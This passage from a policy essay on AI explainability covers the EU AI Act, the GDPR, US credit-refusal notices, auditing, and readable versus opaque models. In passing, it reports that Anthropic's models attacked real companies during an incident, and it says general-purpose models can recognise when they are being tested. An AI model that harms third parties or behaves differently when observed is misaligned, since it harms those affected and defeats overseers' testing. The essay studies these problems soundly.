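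The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the people who oversee a system in use must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. This includes understanding the system's limits, interpreting its output correctly, overriding that output and stopping the system. They must also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what might help. Leaving their use optional is sensible, because explanations often make people more likely to accept wrong advice. It also means that a deployer could buy an explanation tool and assume that it had taken care of supervision.

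The European Commission's *Article 86* gives anyone who believes that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations". These must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR, the article also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output. But it applies only to Annex III uses other than critical infrastructure, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

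Article 86 also requires less detail about the system than the CJEU requires under the GDPR. A bank might comply by writing that its loan officer relied mainly on a credit score and that the score was low because of missed payments. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. This is a reasonable reading of "meaningful", but Article 86 does not state it explicitly.

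### Which EU duties apply now?

The EU had planned to apply most of the high-risk rules from August 2026. In July 2026 it postponed them through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late. The delay affects credit assessment, among other uses, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

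| Rule | Main purpose | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Contesting a decision | Applies |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, for Annex III uses | Supervising a system | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products | Supervising a system | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Contesting a decision | Unclear |
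| AI Act, Article 75a | Checking compliance | Applies |

It is unclear whether Article 86 applies before December 2027. The EU did not postpone the part of the Act that contains it, so its start date was 2 August 2026, the general date given in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III uses as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. A refused applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

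Under Article 111, a high-risk system already in use when the postponed rules take effect will fall under the AI Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private lender that keeps its old scoring model might therefore never have to explain its decisions under the AI Act, though the GDPR could still require it to.

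Article 75a lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces some of these rules, order companies to give it access to their AI systems and explain them. The office can also fine companies that send it misleading information. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the office is responsible for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and for AI in the largest online platforms. It has no general power over banks' credit models.

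### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a computer makes the decision. The lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, stated that the complexity of lenders' algorithms did not excuse them from this duty. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the bureau's guidance as increasingly requiring explainability. Such guidance is easier to withdraw than the regulation, which would still apply without it.

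The notice is much shorter than the explanation the CJEU requires. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and lenders do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A short list can still help someone correct a mistake in their credit record. It is less useful for detecting discrimination, because a lender can list true reasons and omit the one that would reveal it.

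Lenders also have some choice over which reasons come first. Under the commentary, they can compare a refused applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed. In the loan example, comparing the refused applicant with the average one puts missed payments first. But if those who only just passed typically had an income of 32 and three missed payments, the second comparison would leave income as the only reason.

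The US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published four broader principles in 2021. They are not legally binding.

- *Explanation:* the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful:* the intended readers can understand the explanation.
- *Explanation accuracy:* the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
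- *Knowledge limits:* the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first two principles alone would allow a clear but false explanation. The third requires faithfulness, which NIST separates from the accuracy of the decision. The fourth may be the most useful for supervision, though it is not really about explaining outputs. In the experiment with apartment prices, a short warning about an unusual case helped people more than seeing the whole formula.

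### What developers of the most capable models must disclose

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Providers of models that were already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how providers can comply. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a report on each model in this most capable group, with test results and their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety framework and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model.

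Most of this does not explain the model's behaviour. A test report covers what the model did, and the reasons for releasing the model explain a decision people made. These reasons still matter for accountability. McDermid and colleagues stress that people, not just systems, are answerable for decisions made during development, and no analysis of a model can show why a company released it.

Incident reporting rules come closest to requiring an explanation of why a model behaved as it did. Under the code of practice, these reports should include an analysis of the incident's root cause, covering, as far as possible, the outputs that led to it and what contributed to them. But Anthropic had to revise its first account of why its models attacked real companies, so a regulator who accepts an early report as final may have the wrong cause.

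### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

All these duties assume that an explanation from the company helps the person or authority who receives it. Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck, Eric Raidl and Ulrike von Luxburg challenged this assumption in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). They distinguish cooperative situations, such as a developer debugging her own model, from adversarial ones, in which the giver and receiver of an explanation have opposing interests. Most legal disputes are adversarial. For example, an applicant refused by a bank wants to find grounds for a complaint, which the bank would prefer she didn't find.

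Bordt and colleagues argue in three steps that post-hoc explanations cannot serve their purpose under these laws. First, a complex model's output has no single correct post-hoc explanation, because the result depends on the method, its settings and the comparison data, and the methods often disagree. Second, the company makes these choices, and can also choose among similarly accurate models that produce different explanations, so it can select an explanation that suits it without lying. Third, the recipient cannot easily object. An outsider can at best check that the explanations are consistent with the model's decisions, and someone with enough access to do this properly could examine the model directly.

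The two ways of listing reasons under Regulation B show that this takes little dishonesty, but deliberate manipulation can go further. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a classifier could base its decisions on race while LIME and SHAP attributed them to harmless factors. Other researchers have produced simple, fair-looking rules that closely match the outputs of an unfair model. An explanation that omits a protected trait is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores it, though these demonstrations do not show how often companies manipulate explanations. Martens and colleagues warn that explanations can create an illusion of accountability, in which nobody properly examines the real reasons for a decision.

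The argument is strongest against attribution scores, because an applicant cannot test whether missed payments "contributed" more than income. It is easier to hold a bank to a counterfactual explanation. If the bank tells an applicant that an income of 32 would have been enough, she can apply again when she earns that much. A counterfactual can still be selective, as when the bank did not mention the role of an applicant's gender, but even a selective explanation may contain a factual mistake that the applicant can correct. So Bordt and colleagues seem right that a company's explanation cannot prove that its model is lawful, but the explanation can still help someone contest a decision.

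### Auditors, required methods and records

One reply is to give independent auditors access to the system, so that nobody has to rely on the company's explanation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for developers of the most capable models. Auditors would have secure access to a model's internals, training processes and governance records, and could interview staff. They would also choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's. This would remove much of the freedom that worries Bordt and colleagues.

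Access solves only part of the problem. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and recommend the first as a starting point for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors may also be lenient with a company that pays them, and their findings can become outdated within days or weeks as the system changes. A bank's scoring model is much easier to audit, since an auditor can run it on any application and it may stay the same for months.

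A second reply is for the law to specify the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group before any dispute arises. Lenders could then no longer pick the most convenient explanation, and applicants could compare explanations from different lenders. Regulation B does this only in part, because it leaves lenders a choice of comparison group and accepts other methods that give similar results. But companies that know the method in advance could choose a model because its explanations look good under that method, which is another case of Goodhart's law.

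The third reply is to require records that someone else can check, such as the training data, the version of the model, and the inputs and score for each decision. A company that claims its training data was balanced between men and women can then show the data to an inspector. Records that the company had to create before a complaint arose are also harder to adjust to suit that complaint. The EU has some of the powers needed to enforce this. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, and the AI Office can order companies to preserve documents and can appoint independent auditors. Under the amended AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents through the authorities that supervise AI systems.

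The expert's list of a year's scores in the Dun & Bradstreet case would have been a record of this kind. But it would have contained other people's data, so under the CJEU's ruling a judge or data protection authority would see it first and decide how much the customer could see.

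## Could testing or simpler models do the same work without explanations?

A bank whose scoring formula fits on one page could settle many disputes by printing the formula in its refusal letters. A bank with an opaque model could instead publish evidence that the model predicts well and treats applicants fairly. Serious defenders of both ideas think researchers have put too much effort into explaining opaque models.

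### Rudin's case for readable models

The best-known argument for using simpler models instead of explaining complex ones comes from *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). A post-hoc explanation that matched a model in every case could replace the model, so an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, the people who receive it cannot tell whether their own case is among the other 10%.

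This objection works against explanations that imitate the whole model, which are mostly what Rudin has in mind. It works less well against a counterfactual explanation, which can be exactly right about one decision without replacing the model. Rudin instead objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change that would reverse a decision may vary from person to person.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. A machine-learning method produced a much shorter model, which predicts that someone will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

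- he is a man aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences

The two models had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The one with the longer form gives staff more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of the answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73).

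Anyone who reads the short model can see that it treats young men more harshly than young women, but it doesn't include a reason why a court should accept this. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline didn't include a justification either. Still, a defendant who can read the short model's rule can object to it.

### Why a simple model can be as accurate

Rudin attributes such results to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the *Rashomon effect*, in which many different models can describe the same data about equally well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows this with loan records from the credit-scoring company FICO. Seven types of model predicted defaults with 69.7% to 73.8% accuracy, and the most accurate was one that people can read. A decision tree with only seven end points reached about 72%. FICO had released the data for a contest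 in explaining opaque models, and the organisers had not expected a readable one to do as well.

Models that predict defaults equally well can rely on different facts about applicants. When researchers scrambled the figures for the share of available credit each applicant was using, one such model's error rose by 23% and another's did not change. So an accurate explanation of why one model refused an applicant may not apply to another model.

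The effect is largest when outcomes are noisy, meaning the data cannot fully determine them. Whether people repay a loan, for example, depends partly on later events such as illness. Suppose a bank tests a model on 1,000 past applicants and finds it 73% accurate. The standard error of that figure is √(0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. For a 99% accurate model, it would be 0.3 points. On the noisy problem, many more models are therefore too close to the best one for the bank to tell them apart.

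Noise also makes complex models more likely to learn accidents of the training data. According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), analysts respond by using only simpler models, and a larger share of those are about equally good. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues formally that if every complex model has a simple one that makes nearly the same predictions, a large enough set of good models must include some simple ones.

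This makes a good simple model likely, but someone still has to find it. Rudin's methods search for the model with the lowest value of

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. The search can be very slow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, found that those designed to keep models small took much longer to train.

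Recent evidence on tabular data mostly supports Rudin. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a readable model that adds up a curve for each input scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8440 for the best opaque model. The readable model took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while the opaque one took over 19 minutes. But *TabTune* (2025) reports that large models pre-trained on tables are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, an older kind of opaque model. For a bank with 100,000 applicants, two points would mean 2,000 more correct predictions.

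The comparison therefore has to be made for each dataset. One of Rudin's policy proposals would require anyone introducing an opaque model for an important decision to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A stronger proposal would ban the opaque model if a readable one did equally well. The weaker rule seems sensible even to someone who doubts Rudin's general claim, because it would show how much accuracy the opaque model adds.

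A readable model removes doubts about whether an explanation is faithful to the model, but people can still miss the model's faults, as they did in the experiments with apartment prices and census records.

### Language, images and agents

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that complex neural networks dominate image and language tasks. These tasks have little noise, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. Readable rules are also harder to build from the inputs, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Some image classifiers instead compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as a sparrow's head or throat, and add up the similarities. Rudin reported in 2018 that these classifiers were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

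Researchers have tried to build readable parts into language models. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as interpretable by design if changing its readable parts directly changes its output. The paper describes five approaches, all with drawbacks such as less flexible models or more difficult training.

One way to make a model simpler is to remove most of its connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models at OpenAI on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The part of a model needed for a simple task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*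 (2026) found that many individual weights in such models can be explained, unlike those in ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the OpenAI team thinks they are unlikely ever to match the leading models.

An approach that takes fewer resources is to make the model express its output through named concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) introduces Steerling-8B, which has a layer of concepts just before its output. The score for each possible next word is largely a sum of contributions from at most 160 concepts, so a developer can see which concepts favoured a word and strengthen or weaken them. The model averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 to 67.3 for six open models of similar size, most of which used more computation in training.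 After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks, compared with 27.9 to 55.4 for five similar models. In smaller experiments, the penalty for adding the concept layer did not grow with model size.

This result is much better than *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) would suggest, since that survey finds that such models typically do worse than opaque ones on large, complex tasks. But Steerling-8B is only partly readable, because it learnt up to 128 of the 160 concepts without human labels, and an ordinary opaque network decides which concepts are active. A developer might see that the concept of deception contributed to a word, but not why that concept was active. Both teams also tested fairly short answers, not agents that plan and use tools over hundreds of steps.

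### Trusting what works

The second alternative leaves the model opaque and relies on evidence that it performs well. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London compared opaque models with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. But convincing theories have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer returning, until trials showed they were wrong.

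London called a general preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because less accurate models miss diagnoses. He wanted regulators to approve a system only for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions. Developers would first test it against standard care, and someone would keep checking its accuracy once it was in use.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue similarly in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are too unreliable to guide decisions about individual patients, and that thorough validation, including at other hospitals, is a more direct way to make clinical AI safe. The experiments on reliance largely support them, since explanations often made people accept wrong advice.

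In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan points out that people often want interpretability as a means to another end, such as justification or non-discrimination, which they may be able to achieve in other ways. For example, an auditor can look for discrimination by comparing a bank's refusals and mistakes for men and women. Krishnan also distinguishes causes from justifications. In Pedeferri's (2021) summary, when we ask people for the reason behind an answer, we do not want to hear how their neurons fired. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability.

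A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia is a hard case for London's view. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who receive standard care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs that care. This is right, but an accuracy test at the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger, because the test patients would have received the same care. Someone had to notice what the model had learnt about asthma, or think of the problem independently.

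### Conditions that nobody tried

The usual reply to London is that a trial covers only the conditions it was run in. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical AI is a problem when it makes it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings or that doctors make good decisions with it.

For a tool with one narrow task, more trials can answer much of this objection. Rudin mentions a network that used the word "portable" on chest X-rays, which described the equipment rather than the patient. Testing the network at a hospital with different equipment could reveal the loss of accuracy, even if nobody knew the cause. Researchers can also run trials to measure how well doctors and the tool work together.

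The reply is much stronger for general-purpose language models. People use them for far more tasks than anyone can test, and the models can recognise when they are being tested. An explanation can also direct testers to inputs they would not otherwise have tried. One of OpenAI's sparse models had to close lists in computer code with one bracket or two, depending on whether one list was inside another. The researchers found that it estimated the depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. To use invented numbers, one open bracket among 20 symbols gives an average of 0.05, but two among 100 give only 0.02, so the model could mistake a long nested list for a short simple one.

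The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A tester who had seen only good scores on short lists would have had little reason to expect these failures. This small example shows that an explanation and a test can do more together than either does alone.

### Which purposes still need an explanation?

| Purpose | Could an alternative serve it? |
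|---|---|
| Approving a tool for one narrow task | Yes, with trials in the settings where people will use it |
| Detecting discrimination between groups | Largely, by comparing decisions and error rates |
| Deciding whether to follow a piece of advice | Often, with evidence the person can check or a warning about an unusual case |
| Repairing a fault | Sometimes, by searching the training data |
| Contesting a decision | Only with a readable model, which supplies the explanation itself |
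| Finding out why an agent caused harm | No |
| Predicting how a model that recognises tests will behave in use | Probably not |

A refused applicant cannot use the model's average accuracy to contest a decision, because the bank may have the wrong payment record for that person. Pearson quotes Babic and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical of explainable AI in health care, as accepting that some accuracy may be worth giving up for procedural fairness.

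Tests after an incident are essential, but their job is to decide between explanations, as in Anthropic's reruns of its models.

Predicting how a model will behave outside tests is the most demanding purpose of explanations. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole, which explanations of its separate parts do not provide. Anthropic's and DeepMind's interpretability teams have largely given up on understanding whole systems for now, so testers have to work with explanations of particular behaviours and check each one by experiment.
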